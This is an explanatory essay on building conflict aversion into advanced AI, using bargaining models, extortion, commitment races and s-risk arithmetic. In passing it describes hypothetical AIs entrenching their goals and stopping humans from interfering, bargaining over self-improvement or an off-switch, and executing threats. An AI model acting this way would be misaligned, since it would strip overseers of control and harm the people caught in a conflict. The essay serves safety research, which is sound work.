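# Conflict-averse dispositions in advanced AI as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

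## What conflict between AI systems is, and what it means to be averse to it

A conflict-averse disposition in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a stable tendency to avoid starting, escalating or prolonging conflict with other agents. Some researchers want developers to build this tendency into advanced AI to lower the risk of catastrophe. They are concerned with a world where many capable systems act for different companies, governments and individuals whose interests only partly overlap. A dispute between two such systems could lead to a war or to one of them carrying out a threat, and some of the damage might be permanent. Critics reply that an agent known for giving in attracts extortion, and that a developer who builds one will be at a disadvantage against developers who do not. The debate draws on cooperative AI, a young research field; game theory, the mathematical study of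 choices whose results depend on what others choose; and political science research on why states go to war.

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals with some independence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when such agents interact, uses "principal" to mean the person or organisation an agent acts for. According to the survey, groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions and recommend actions to military commanders.

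### A quarrel between two firms

Two firms, Ash and Birch, ran a joint venture that has closed. Its account holds £100,000, the contract is vague about how to divide the money, and each firm has handed the negotiation to an AI agent. If the agents cannot agree, the firms will go to court. Legal fees and delay will cost £40,000, and the judge will award the remaining £60,000 to one side.

A conflict is an outcome of a dispute that destroys value a settlement would have saved, as a court case can. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* counts an outcome as costly conflict if every agent involved prefers some other outcome to it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area.) Hammond and colleagues use a broader definition that includes cases without a dispute, such as fishing fleets that empty a shared sea. The narrower sense is enough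 here, since it covers lawsuits, wars and threats that are carried out.

Accommodation means lowering one's own demands, or granting the other side's, to avoid conflict. For example, Birch's agent might open by asking for £60,000 and then come down to £45,000 to keep the firms out of court.

Now suppose Ash offers £20,000 and Birch's agent replies that Birch will sue. This is a threat but not extortion, because Birch expects a judge to award more than £20,000 and would sue anyway. It would be extortion if Birch's agent threatened to flood Ash's web shop with fake bad reviews unless Birch got £70,000, because Birch would otherwise have no wish to do that harm. If Ash refuses and the agent posts the reviews, the result is an executed threat, which benefits nobody because Ash has lost customers and Birch has paid for the campaign.

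Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as something that binds an actor to a course of action, so that it cannot back out or would lose something by doing so. A commitment is credible when others believe it. Birch could lock its agent's instructions so that the agent cannot accept less than £60,000, and then prove this to Ash. This works well for Birch if Ash's agent can still accept less. If Ash has made the same commitment, the demands total £120,000 and the firms go to court, though neither wanted to. Commitments can serve honest or dishonest ends. A ransomware gang earns more if it can bind itself to restore victims' files on payment, and a potential victim is safer if it can bind itself never to pay.

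### The bargaining range

We can model the dispute, without the pounds, as two agents contesting a resource worth 100. A fight destroys 40, and each agent has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each expects ½ × 60 = 30 from fighting. Any split that gives each at least 30 leaves neither worse off than a fight would. Ash's share can therefore be anywhere from 30 to 70, which is the bargaining range.

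The range is always exactly as wide as the loss from fighting. If the resource is worth V, a fight destroys c, and Ash wins with probability p, then Ash will accept no less than p(V − c), and Birch will concede no more than p(V − c) + c. The difference is c, whatever Ash's chance of winning. If that chance is 80 per cent, for example, the range moves to 48–88 but is still 40 wide.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would all prefer to a risky and costly war. Powell (2006) compares the resources at stake to a pie. Fighting usually destroys some of the pie, so some division of it before the war would have left each side with more than it will have afterwards. Political scientists call the question of why states fight anyway the inefficiency puzzle of war, and much of the work on AI conflict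 starts from it.

Overconfidence is part of the answer. Settlement becomes impossible once the amounts the two sides expect to win by fighting add up to more than 100. If the fight leaves 60 to win, that happens only when the agents' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to more than about 167 per cent (84 per cent each, say, or 95 and 75). If the fight destroyed only 10, estimates of 56 per cent each would be enough. Overconfidence is thus less likely to cause very destructive fights than less destructive ones, which is mildly reassuring about catastrophes.

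This is only mildly reassuring because conflict can also arise in other ways. Clifton lists an inability to make binding promises. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot convince its rival that it will honour today's deal, so the rival attacks now. He also lists preferences that make fighting attractive in itself, and incompatible commitments like those of the two locked agents above, who cannot reach a deal even with a wide bargaining range because each is committed to taking 60.

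### Being able to cooperate and tending to

A capability is what a system can do, and a disposition (some writers say propensity) is what it tends to do. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws the distinction this way. Ash's agent might be very good at finding fair splits and checking promises, and still take Birch to court because its training rewarded it for beating the other side. Birch's agent might be strongly inclined to settle, but fail because it cannot tell whether Ash's lock is real.

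Behaviour alone often doesn't show which of the two is missing. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark in which Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 language models manage shared fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource only 54 per cent of the time. They may not have foreseen the collapse, or they may have foreseen it and taken too much anyway. The same survey reports a war-game by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models ran eight nation-states. All five models tested escalated in some form even when they had peaceful alternatives. That looks more like a problem of disposition, though a model could also have misjudged where its moves would lead. These are old models, so the results are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for describing current systems.

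The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, argued in a 2021 account of its work that an agent's disposition matters more than the bargaining techniques it is given. A badly motivated agent may never use those techniques, whereas an agent that strongly wants an efficient agreement can be expected to work them out for itself. This argument seems right but incomplete. The same account lists several causes of conflict that could lead even well-aligned agents to fight, including incompatible commitments. An agent that wants to agree can still make a disastrous commitment in good faith, because it may not know what the other side has already committed to.

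### Where the idea comes from

The Center on Long-Term Risk began posting its research agenda on cooperation and conflict between transformative AI systems in December 2019 and published it as a single document in January 2020. (Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Jesse Clifton wrote the agenda, as well as the account of costly conflict above. The group came to the subject through s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It believed that threats against what altruists care about, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI help, might be among the largest sources of expected future suffering. The agenda covered credible commitment, methods of peaceful bargaining, and surrogate goals, which are harmless goals added to an agent so that others threaten those instead of its original goals.

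*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) followed within the year, with a broader and more optimistic programme. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and their opening examples were self-driving cars and pandemic preparedness. The paper called for AI research to move away from games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because such situations are rare. If two players each have two options and rank the four possible results, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. The paper organised the field around understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions.

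Those are nearly all capabilities, by design. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given. Making an agent want what its principal wants is a "vertical" problem, which they leave largely to alignment research. Their version of cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems between several principals, all of whose preferences count. Ash and Birch would both welcome a tool that proved whether a lock was real, but neither asked for a negotiator that cared about the other firm.

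*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when work aimed specifically at conflict would achieve anything. In the introduction to that series, the Center on Long-Term Risk writes that the goal of cooperative AI "is not to make agents prosocial". It treats shaping preferences, for example by choosing training environments that do not select for spite, as a separate kind of intervention. Cooperative AI and preference shaping can overlap, since better tools for commitment might let self-interested principals bind themselves to building prosocial agents.

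Researchers have since begun to treat dispositions as a separate topic. Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and they list "cooperative dispositions" among six research directions for addressing conflict. They cite experiments in which simple learning agents cooperated better once researchers made them value future rewards more or dislike unequal outcomes. They also suggest removing vengefulness and zero-sum thinking from training data. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes propensities a high priority for funding but warns that cooperativeness should not mean pure altruism. Its example is an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Few people would deploy such an agent,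 because any opponent could exploit it.

### Four things "conflict-averse" can mean

People who argue about conflict-averse AI may have quite different traits in mind, and in the 100-unit dispute the traits come apart.

A conflict-averse agent may demand less. Suppose Ash's agent must name its demand before it sees Birch's, which is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60. If the two demands add up to more than 100, there is a fight, and if they add up to less, Birch keeps the difference.

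| Ash demands | Chance of a fight | Ash's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 in 3 | 40 |
| 50 | 1 in 3 | 43.3 |
| 40 | none | 40 |

A purely self-interested agent picks 50, while an accommodating one picks 40, giving up 3.3 on average to remove a one-in-three chance of destroying 40. This leaves the two firms better off in total, because the loss it prevents averages 13.3. Ash gives up more if Birch's agent notices the habit and starts asking for 70, expecting Ash to come down again.

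Suppose the fake reviews Birch threatens would cost Ash 20. If Ash refuses, it now expects 30 from court minus that 20, so the least it can sensibly accept falls from 30 to 10, even though Birch's legal case is no stronger. An agent's give-in rate is the probability that it concedes when threatened. This rate can be high or low whatever the agent's opening demands are. One agent might ask for a modest 40 and refuse every extortionate demand, while another opens at 70 and gives in to the first threat. A high give-in rate makes threatening profitable, which a modest opening demand does not do by itself.

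Another form of conflict aversion is the absence of spite, or not wanting to harm others. A spiteful agent values the frustration of another agent's preferences for its own sake. If Birch's agent counts each unit that Ash gets as half a unit lost to itself, it minds a court case less, because Ash suffers too, and won't settle for less than about 43. With two such agents, the bargaining range shrinks from 30–70 to roughly 43–57. Clifton thinks agents that lose nothing at all from conflict are quite unlikely, but milder spite still leaves less room for error when the agents are unsure of each other or have made rash commitments.

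Finally, an agent may be risk-averse in resources, meaning that it values each further unit less than the last. Such an agent prefers a modest sure gain to a gamble with a higher average. Going to court offers an even chance of 60 or nothing. If the agent values an amount by its square root, that gamble is worth only as much to it as a certain 15, so it will settle for anything above 15. Two such agents can agree on any split that gives each of them between 15 and 85. The wider range makes a fight less likely, but it also means that a rival who knows about the trait can offer 16 and expect the agent to accept.

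The objection that conflict-averse agents invite extortion is therefore much stronger for some traits than for others. It applies most to conceding to threats. It also applies somewhat to making low demands and disliking gambles, since a rival can learn to exploit both. It hardly applies to a lack of spite, because an agent that wishes Birch no harm can still turn down an offer of 29.

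## Weighing irreversible conflict against the cost of giving way

A lawsuit that wastes £40,000 is no reason to redesign a negotiator. The case for building conflict aversion into AI rests on much larger disputes, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Conflict between powerful AI systems could be catastrophic.
2. Nobody could undo the damage.
3. Most concessions are bounded, and whoever makes them can recover.
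4. So an agent that is unsure whether a dispute will end in conflict should err toward accommodation.

This argument is a reconstruction. Researchers who study AI conflict defend the first two premises in print, but they seldom state the third, and they rarely recommend accommodation in general in their agendas.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as agents become more capable. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the Cold War as a time when strategic threats put civilisation in danger. That example is a reason to take the risk seriously, but the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, so we can learn little from it about how often such threats go wrong.

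The argument for permanence comes from DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*. A persistent state is one that the world, once in it, stays in for a very long time or forever. An AI could create one by defeating its rivals, fixing its own goals in place and stopping humans from interfering. It would probably want to, because an agent judges plans by its present goals and so has reason to make its successors share them. Human extinction would be permanent too. But a war that killed millions and left the survivors free to rebuild would be catastrophic without being permanent, so the second premise is true of only some of the conflicts the first covers.

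The reconstructed argument goes furthest beyond its sources in its conclusion. Clifton looks for "peaceful bargaining strategies" that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to fighting. Simply giving in would usually fail the second condition. Clifton's agenda also discusses Tobias Baumann's proposal for surrogate goals, under which an agent should concede to threats about as readily as its principal would. Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation as agents looking for ways to improve their welfare jointly, which also differs from one side yielding.

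*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) is an essay in the *Better Futures* series from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats from being carried out, even if this requires sacrifices. But this can be done without giving in to the people who make the threats, and they also count resources lost to extortion as a harm.

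### How much a concession may cost

An agent that doesn't know whether its opponent will back down can make two mistakes. It can give way when the opponent would have backed down, and so concede something needlessly. Or it can stand firm when the opponent won't back down, and bring on the catastrophe. The second mistake does far more harm, but the first may happen far more often.

To compare them, let L be the gap in value between a future without the catastrophe and a future with it. Let Δp be the amount by which the disposition lowers the probability of catastrophe. And let c now stand for the expected concession: everything the disposition gives away on average, including in disputes that would have stayed peaceful anyway. The disposition adds Δp × L in expectation and subtracts c, so it is worth having only if

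c < Δp × L

Suppose the future is worth 100 if all goes well, and the disposition lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has good estimates of these quantities.

| Value of the future after conflict | L | Most the disposition may cost | Fall in risk needed to justify a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (a damaged world) | 50 | 0.5 | 20 points |
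| 0 (nothing left) | 100 | 1 | 10 points |
| −300 (worse than nothing) | 400 | 4 | 2.5 points |

A one-in-four chance of an outcome valued at −300 cancels out a three-in-four chance of the good future, valued at 100. Someone who thinks conflict could lead to the −300 outcome should be willing to give up four times as much to avoid conflict as someone who expects it to lead to an outcome valued at zero.

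Even a limit of 4 is not large, because it has to cover every dispute the agent will ever have. If the agent gives away 0.1 in each of fifty disputes, it has given up 5 in total, which is too much in every row of the table, though each concession looked trivial at the time. The test also assumes that the disposition lowers the risk. If concessions attract enough further threats, Δp could be zero or negative, and then no concession is worth making.

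The value of c also depends on who measures it. Ash's owners count everything Ash gives up, while an impartial observer counts only the difference between what Ash and Birch would do with the resources. If Ash gives up 10 and Birch puts it to a use that the observer values at 7, the observer's c is 3. A government deciding what to require of all developers could therefore accept concessions that no single developer would choose.

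### When the damage is suffering

People who worry most about s-risks have in mind catastrophes that make the future worse than nothing. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she adds something to the world that Bob regards as terrible, rather than only removing something good, which is how a future can be worth less than zero. The essay suggests that such threats are also more effective, because Alice usually gets more leverage for the same sacrifice by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to destroy something Bob likes.

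How much this matters depends heavily on how much weight bad things get relative to good ones. Suppose executed threats use up 1 per cent of all resources. Forethought calculates that if good and bad weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do instead. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing.

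On the scale used above, L is 2 for someone who weighs good and bad equally and 101 for someone who weighs bad things 100 times as heavily. For a one-percentage-point fall in risk, the first person should accept losing at most 0.02 and the second about 1. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore differ about fiftyfold in the loss they should accept for the same fall in risk.

The same arithmetic limits who can use the −300 row of the table. If good and bad weigh equally, the worst possible future is −100, in which every resource in the universe goes into executed threats. To reach −300, a unit of resources has to do at least three times as much harm when used badly as it does good when used well. This could be a moral judgement about suffering, or a matter of fact if the worst harms turn out to take far fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for them.

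On some of the moral views DiGiovanni describes, a gain in happiness can justify an increase in suffering only if the gain is much larger. The strictest negative utilitarians reject any such trade when the suffering is intense. For them, L is in effect infinite compared with resources, so even a tiny fall in the risk justifies any concession that doesn't itself cause suffering. The test then gives little guidance, because the answer depends on whether Δp is slightly above or slightly below zero, which nobody can tell. Classical utilitarians can prioritize a flourishing future over reducing s-risks if they think those risks are unlikely enough.

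DiGiovanni argues that reducing severe suffering is a robust aim under moral uncertainty, since most views favour it even when they disagree about what is positively good. This seems right, but people who agree that suffering is bad can still disagree enormously about how much of the future they would give up to prevent it.

A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, commenting on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, agreed that conflict and executed threats are the most plausible routes to an s-risk. But the reviewer expected other safety research to do more good unless s-risks completely dwarf extinction, because an AI that is indifferent to people seems more likely than one with a reason to make them suffer. DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks look much less likely than extinction and have no direct empirical evidence. Forethought says that it has not looked into threats in depth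 and that little public writing exists, partly because learning about the subject can itself make threats more likely. The 1 per cent in its calculation is therefore an illustration of how the weights work, not a forecast.

Calling an outcome an "s-risk" doesn't establish how large L is either. Another commenter on the agenda pointed out that an intergalactic civilisation could cause more suffering than Earth has ever seen by devoting 0.01 per cent of its resources to simulations full of suffering. For someone who weighs good and bad equally, that would still lower the value of the future by only 0.02 out of 100.

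### What irreversibility adds

So far, irreversible damage has counted only as very large damage, but economists have a separate account of why irreversibility matters. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) analysed decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after it is built on. If people may learn in the meantime how much they value the wilderness, leaving it alone for now is worth more than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

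Suppose an AI agent must decide whether to fight a rival over a mining region. Fighting gains the agent 20 if the rival is weak and loses it 10 if the rival is strong. Each is equally likely, so fighting now is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead let the rival work the mines for a year, which loses it 3, and learn during that year whether the rival is strong. It would then fight only if the rival is weak, so waiting is worth ½ × 20 − 3 = 7 on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though fighting now has a positive expected value.

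Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how quasi-option value relates to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck had identified in business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one has waited. In the mining example, waiting without learning would be worth 5 − 3 = 2, so the learning is worth 7 − 2 = 5. Dixit and Pindyck's option value, which the agent needs for its decision, is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, or 7 − 5 = 2.

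Option value is therefore more a reason to wait than a reason to yield. If the agent would learn nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 2 and fighting would be worth 5, so it should fight now. An accommodating agent benefits only if it uses the extra time to check the rival's strength, verify a threat or find a better deal.

DiGiovanni also reports MacAskill's moral argument for putting human survival first, which is that people who survive can go on to work out what is really valuable. DiGiovanni counters that survival may not be enough, because humanity may no longer be able to act on what it learns if AI systems permanently take control or if people settle distant parts of space before they have thought things through. The same applies to surrender, since an agent that avoids a war by accepting a permanent ruler keeps everyone alive without keeping their options open.

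### Concessions that cannot be taken back

The premise that concessions are recoverable is the weakest part of the argument. The OECD notes that benefits and costs can both be irreversible. In the mining example, the rival might spend its year fortifying the region so that nobody can ever take it back. If the chance of this is r, waiting is worth (1 − r) × 10 − 3. This falls below 5 once r exceeds 20 per cent, which reverses the decision.

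Some concessions do lasting damage by transferring power. In the earlier example, Ash and Birch each have an even chance in court, so a settlement in the middle of the bargaining range gives Ash 50 per cent of the stakes. Suppose Ash hands over documents to placate Birch, and these cut Ash's chance of winning to 40 per cent. Only 60 of the 100 units survive a court case, so Ash expects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from going to court, down from 30. Ash's range of possible shares moves from 30–70 to 24–64, and the middle falls to 44. If the documents are useful in later disputes too, Ash loses 6 per cent of the stakes every time. Powerful AI systems might concede computer chips, weapons or territory instead of documents.

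An agent that foresees this may have good reason to refuse, or even to attack while it is still strong. An accommodating agent wouldn't attack, but if it keeps giving away power, it may only be postponing the dispute until it is weaker.

Other concessions are permanent because the agreement is. Forethought mostly imagines groups bargaining before widespread space settlement, when they would be trading claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. It also expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would solve the problem of promises that don't bind but would also mean that nobody could get out of a bad deal. An agent that agrees to give up 10 per cent of the future has lost 10, when a one-point fall in risk justified giving up only between 0.5 and 4. The loss could be much larger. Forethought warns that people with the right values may be less inclined to threaten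 others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever carried out. Even if conflict would leave −300, the disposition would have to lower the risk by 15 points to justify losing 60.

To allow for such cases, let c be the recoverable part of the concession, r the probability that giving way leads to a permanent loss, and D the size of that loss. The disposition is then worth having only if

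c + r × D < Δp × L

Suppose nothing of value would remain after either a conflict or a takeover by a rival that concessions had strengthened. Then D and L are both 100. If c is 0.2 and the disposition lowers the risk of catastrophic conflict by one percentage point, it must raise the risk of permanent defeat by less than 0.8 of a percentage point. Assuming a bigger catastrophe hardly strengthens the case for the disposition, because the loss from surrender grows with it. Since the two outcomes are similarly bad, the choice depends mainly on which is more likely.

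The s-risk version can tolerate a larger increase in the risk of permanent defeat. If conflict would leave a value of −300 and surrender would leave 0, then L is 400, D is still 100, and the risk may rise by up to 3.8 points. But this assumes that the winner does nothing terrible with what it gains. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* warns about worlds where each actor has its own territory and defence is much stronger than attack. Such worlds may be peaceful, but nobody can stop an actor from creating suffering inside its own borders. Suppose an agent permanently concedes 10 per cent of all resources, and the recipient spends a tenth of that share on things that the agent's principal considers 100 times as bad as ordinary uses are good. The principal loses 10 in resources and another 100 in harm, which is more than if the future had been empty. Giving suffering a heavy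 weight therefore makes conflict look worse, but it can do the same for concessions.

The argument still holds for payments an agent can earn back and for leases that actually expire, though an expiry date offers little protection if the other side will by then be too strong to evict. It can also hold for permanent concessions that give up very little. In one of Forethought's examples, most people would be satisfied with a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they want.

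Such bargains require at least one side to reach a point where it has enough. Forethought thinks large gains from trade are unlikely when both sides value each additional galaxy as much as the last, and that great wealth and AI-assisted reflection could make such preferences more common. If so, permanent concessions that sacrifice little may be hardest to find in the disputes with the most at stake.

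## Checking whether a disposition would prevent conflict that alignment and capability would not

A conflict-averse disposition is worth making concessions for only if it prevents conflicts that would otherwise happen. If advanced AI systems would settle their disputes anyway, or would stop fighting once they did what their overseers want, then Δp is close to zero and even small concessions are wasted.

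In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni worked out what has to be true for technical work on AI conflict to make a difference. AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid conflict. And intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want, must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing it. This gives four situations, and at least one of the first two and one of the last two must arise:

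- The AIs don't mind fighting. For example, a developer trains two agents in contests that reward only the winner, and each comes to prefer ruining the other to any settlement.
- The AIs do mind, but they aren't capable enough to avoid it. Two national AI systems might be able to disable each other's power grids years before either can prove that it won't.
- Alignment succeeds but isn't enough. A government's AI wants what its ministers want, but an attack has cut it off from them, and it misjudges how much they would give up to avoid a wider war.
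- Alignment fails, but developers can still make conflict less likely. An AI ends up with goals that nobody intended, but it has no wish to harm other agents because its developers never rewarded it for beating them.

Preventing conflict could still matter after alignment has failed and people have lost control, because a war between misaligned systems could make the outcome worse than extinction.

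All this concerns conflict that none of the human principals would endorse after careful reflection. If Ash's owners really want to ruin Birch, an obedient agent will help them, and the problem lies with the owners.

### The view that advanced AI will cooperate anyway

Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. If the hypothesis is right, the second situation is only temporary. Clifton describes two tools that AI systems might have and humans lack. An agent could copy itself and let its rival inspect the copy until the rival understands the agent's commitments. Two agents could also agree on a treaty and then build a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

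The legal scholar Eidenmüller makes a similar prediction about ordinary negotiations in *Game Over* (2024). He argues that AI will give the parties more information and make bargaining much cheaper, so quick agreement near the middle of a visible bargaining range could become normal. He adds that sophisticated negotiators will shift the range. Ash might do this by finding evidence that raises its chance of winning in court. The parties then compete at an earlier stage, which may still be wasteful.

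Clifton gives three reasons why very capable agents might still fight. Building a more transparent successor could take too long when rivals are advancing quickly. Agents could also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. Finally, some facts may be too complex to disclose. For example, a short proof can't show how willing a distant civilisation is to fight if the only way to find out is to run simulations of it that require a lot of computation. Inspecting copies is also difficult in practice, because Birch has to know that the copy it receives matches the agent Ash will actually use.

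Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, question whether skill at cooperating would develop at all. They argue that most AI research trains agents as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, but deploying an agent changes the world because others respond to it. For instance, a pricing agent trained on last year's market might face thousands of rivals that adjust to its prices. An extremely capable problem-solver that learned alone could therefore be bad at cooperating. However, this objection applies to one way of training, and developers could instead train agents among other agents.

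In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni takes a position between the two camps, expecting smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict but finding many of the specific arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. That seems reasonable. The optimistic view is most plausible for mature systems that have had time to build tools for verifying each other's promises. It is much less plausible for the first powerful systems, which are also the ones whose dispositions today's developers are most likely to influence.

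### When the two sides know different things

Whether a disposition helps depends on why the agents would fight. One possible cause is overconfidence. If each side in the 100-unit dispute believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 from fighting, so no split satisfies both. If the odds are actually even, each will get only 30 on average from fighting.

Suppose Ash's agent dislikes conflict and counts a fight as 8 units worse than its material result. It will now accept 46, which leaves Birch the 54 it insists on. Ash's agent believes it has given up 8 units by not fighting, but if the odds are actually even, it has gained 16. A mild disposition can therefore require very little sacrifice when both sides are overconfident. If Ash really did have a 90 per cent chance of winning, its agent would have given up the 8 units.

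Agents can also fight without being overconfident when one of them has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight. Suppose Ash makes a single final offer to Birch, and only Birch knows whether its case is strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. Birch will accept nothing below 48 if its case is strong, but will accept 12 if it is weak. If Ash offers 48, it avoids court and keeps 52. If Ash offers 12, it keeps 88 when Birch's case is weak, but when the case is strong, Birch refuses and Ash can expect only 12 from going to court.

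If Ash thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Birch is weak, the low offer is worth 57.6 to Ash on average. A purely self-interested agent will make that offer and accept a 40 per cent chance of a fight. A conflict-averse agent might offer 48 instead, giving up 5.6 on average to prevent an average loss of 16. The disposition reduces conflict here, although a weak Birch now gets 48 when it would have accepted 12.

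Better disclosure could prevent the same fight without the giveaway. Clifton explains that being able to prove one's strength is sometimes enough. If every strong Birch shows its evidence, Ash can infer that a Birch that shows none is weak. But a military AI may be unable to prove its strength without exposing a secret weapon that its rival could then learn to defeat. Clifton suggests that the agents could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires.

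In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between AI systems and people. He thinks the two sides are unusually likely to disagree about who would win, because benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory and nobody has fought such a war. AIs and humans may also analyse evidence differently. Some human leaders may assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their chance of victory at 100 per cent.

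Some of these reasons also apply to disputes between two AI systems, which would likewise lack a record of past wars. Others don't, since two similar systems might analyse the evidence similarly. Goldstein also limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. A vastly stronger system would lose almost nothing by fighting, so a bargain would save little. An aversion to conflict could still restrain such a system where better bargaining tools would not.

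### Promises that nobody can rely on

Even if both sides know the odds, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose Ash and Birch are contesting something that yields 100 units a year for five years. A fight destroys 40 per cent of the remaining yield and permanently decides who gets the rest. The two are equally strong today, but from next year Birch would win 90 per cent of the time.

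If Ash fights now, it expects half of the remaining 300, which is 150. If it waits, Birch could hand over the entire first year's 100. But once Birch is strong, it can push Ash down to what Ash would get by fighting then, which is 10 per cent of 240, or 24. Ash would end up with 124, so it attacks. An equal split for all five years would give each side 250, but Birch can't bind itself to that.

A conflict-averse disposition can help on either side. If Ash minds fighting enough, it will accept the 124 and let Birch overtake it, which avoids the war but leaves Ash to bear the loss. It would be better for Birch to be the restrained one. If Birch gives up the whole first year's yield, it needs to leave Ash only 12.5 units a year after that to make peace worth 150 to Ash. But Ash has to believe in this restraint before Birch has shown it, so a disposition that nobody can verify won't stop a frightened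 rival from starting a preventive war.

Goldstein expects power shifts of this kind to be a particular problem with AI, because its abilities may rise suddenly and AI systems may help improve themselves. He points out that some bargains would themselves shift power. If people and AI systems disagree about whether the AIs should be allowed to improve themselves, every compromise that allows some improvement also makes the AIs stronger. A compromise over an off-switch would also shift power.

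He also describes how hard it is to keep a war limited. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities because both sides have cities to lose, but AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So holding back makes sense only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If both sides could see that the other was reluctant to escalate, they might be confident enough to hold back.

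### Commitments that collide

Better technology might solve the problems of private information and weak promises. Miscoordination is harder to solve, because agents can fight even when they can make perfectly credible commitments. If Ash and Birch each lock in a demand for 60, as in the earlier example, they fight and each expects 30. Either would have accepted 40 if it had known that the other's demand was locked in.

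Taking the risk can still be rational for each of them. Suppose a locked agent gets 60 and a flexible one gets 40 when they meet, while two flexible agents split the resource equally. The table shows how much Ash can expect to get, depending on how likely it thinks Birch is to lock. In the last column, Ash counts a fight as 20 units worse than its material result.

| Chance that Birch locks | Ash stays flexible | Ash locks | Ash locks but dislikes conflict |
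|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| 30% | 47 | 51 | 45 |
| 60% | 44 | 42 | 30 |

An indifferent agent locks whenever it thinks the chance that Birch will lock is below 50 per cent. A conflict-averse agent locks only if it puts that chance below 25 per cent. But if both agents are conflict-averse and know it, each may conclude that locking is safe because the other is unlikely to do it. Both would then lock, causing the collision they wanted to avoid.

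The competition to commit first is called a commitment race. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and also cowards, because they adapt to whatever commitments they discover. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. The outcome of a commitment race depends on who learns of whose commitment before choosing, which may differ from the order in which the commitments were made. Agents have an incentive to commit early, and so before they have thought carefully.

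An agent that dislikes conflict has a further reason to commit early, because it can foresee that it will give in if Birch commits first, and that Birch can foresee this too. It may therefore commit to refusing unfair demands, hoping to deter others from making them. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that do this by committing to punish bullies. Their standards of fairness differ slightly, and years later they end up in an all-out war.

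His two standards are formulas from bargaining theory, and they can give surprisingly different splits. Suppose the agents are dividing 100 units of computing power, get nothing without a deal, and Birch can't use more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Since that is 100 for Ash and 50 for Birch, Ash gets about 67 and Birch 33. If each agent has committed to the standard that favours it, they demand about 117 units between them, and each believes it is only resisting bullying.

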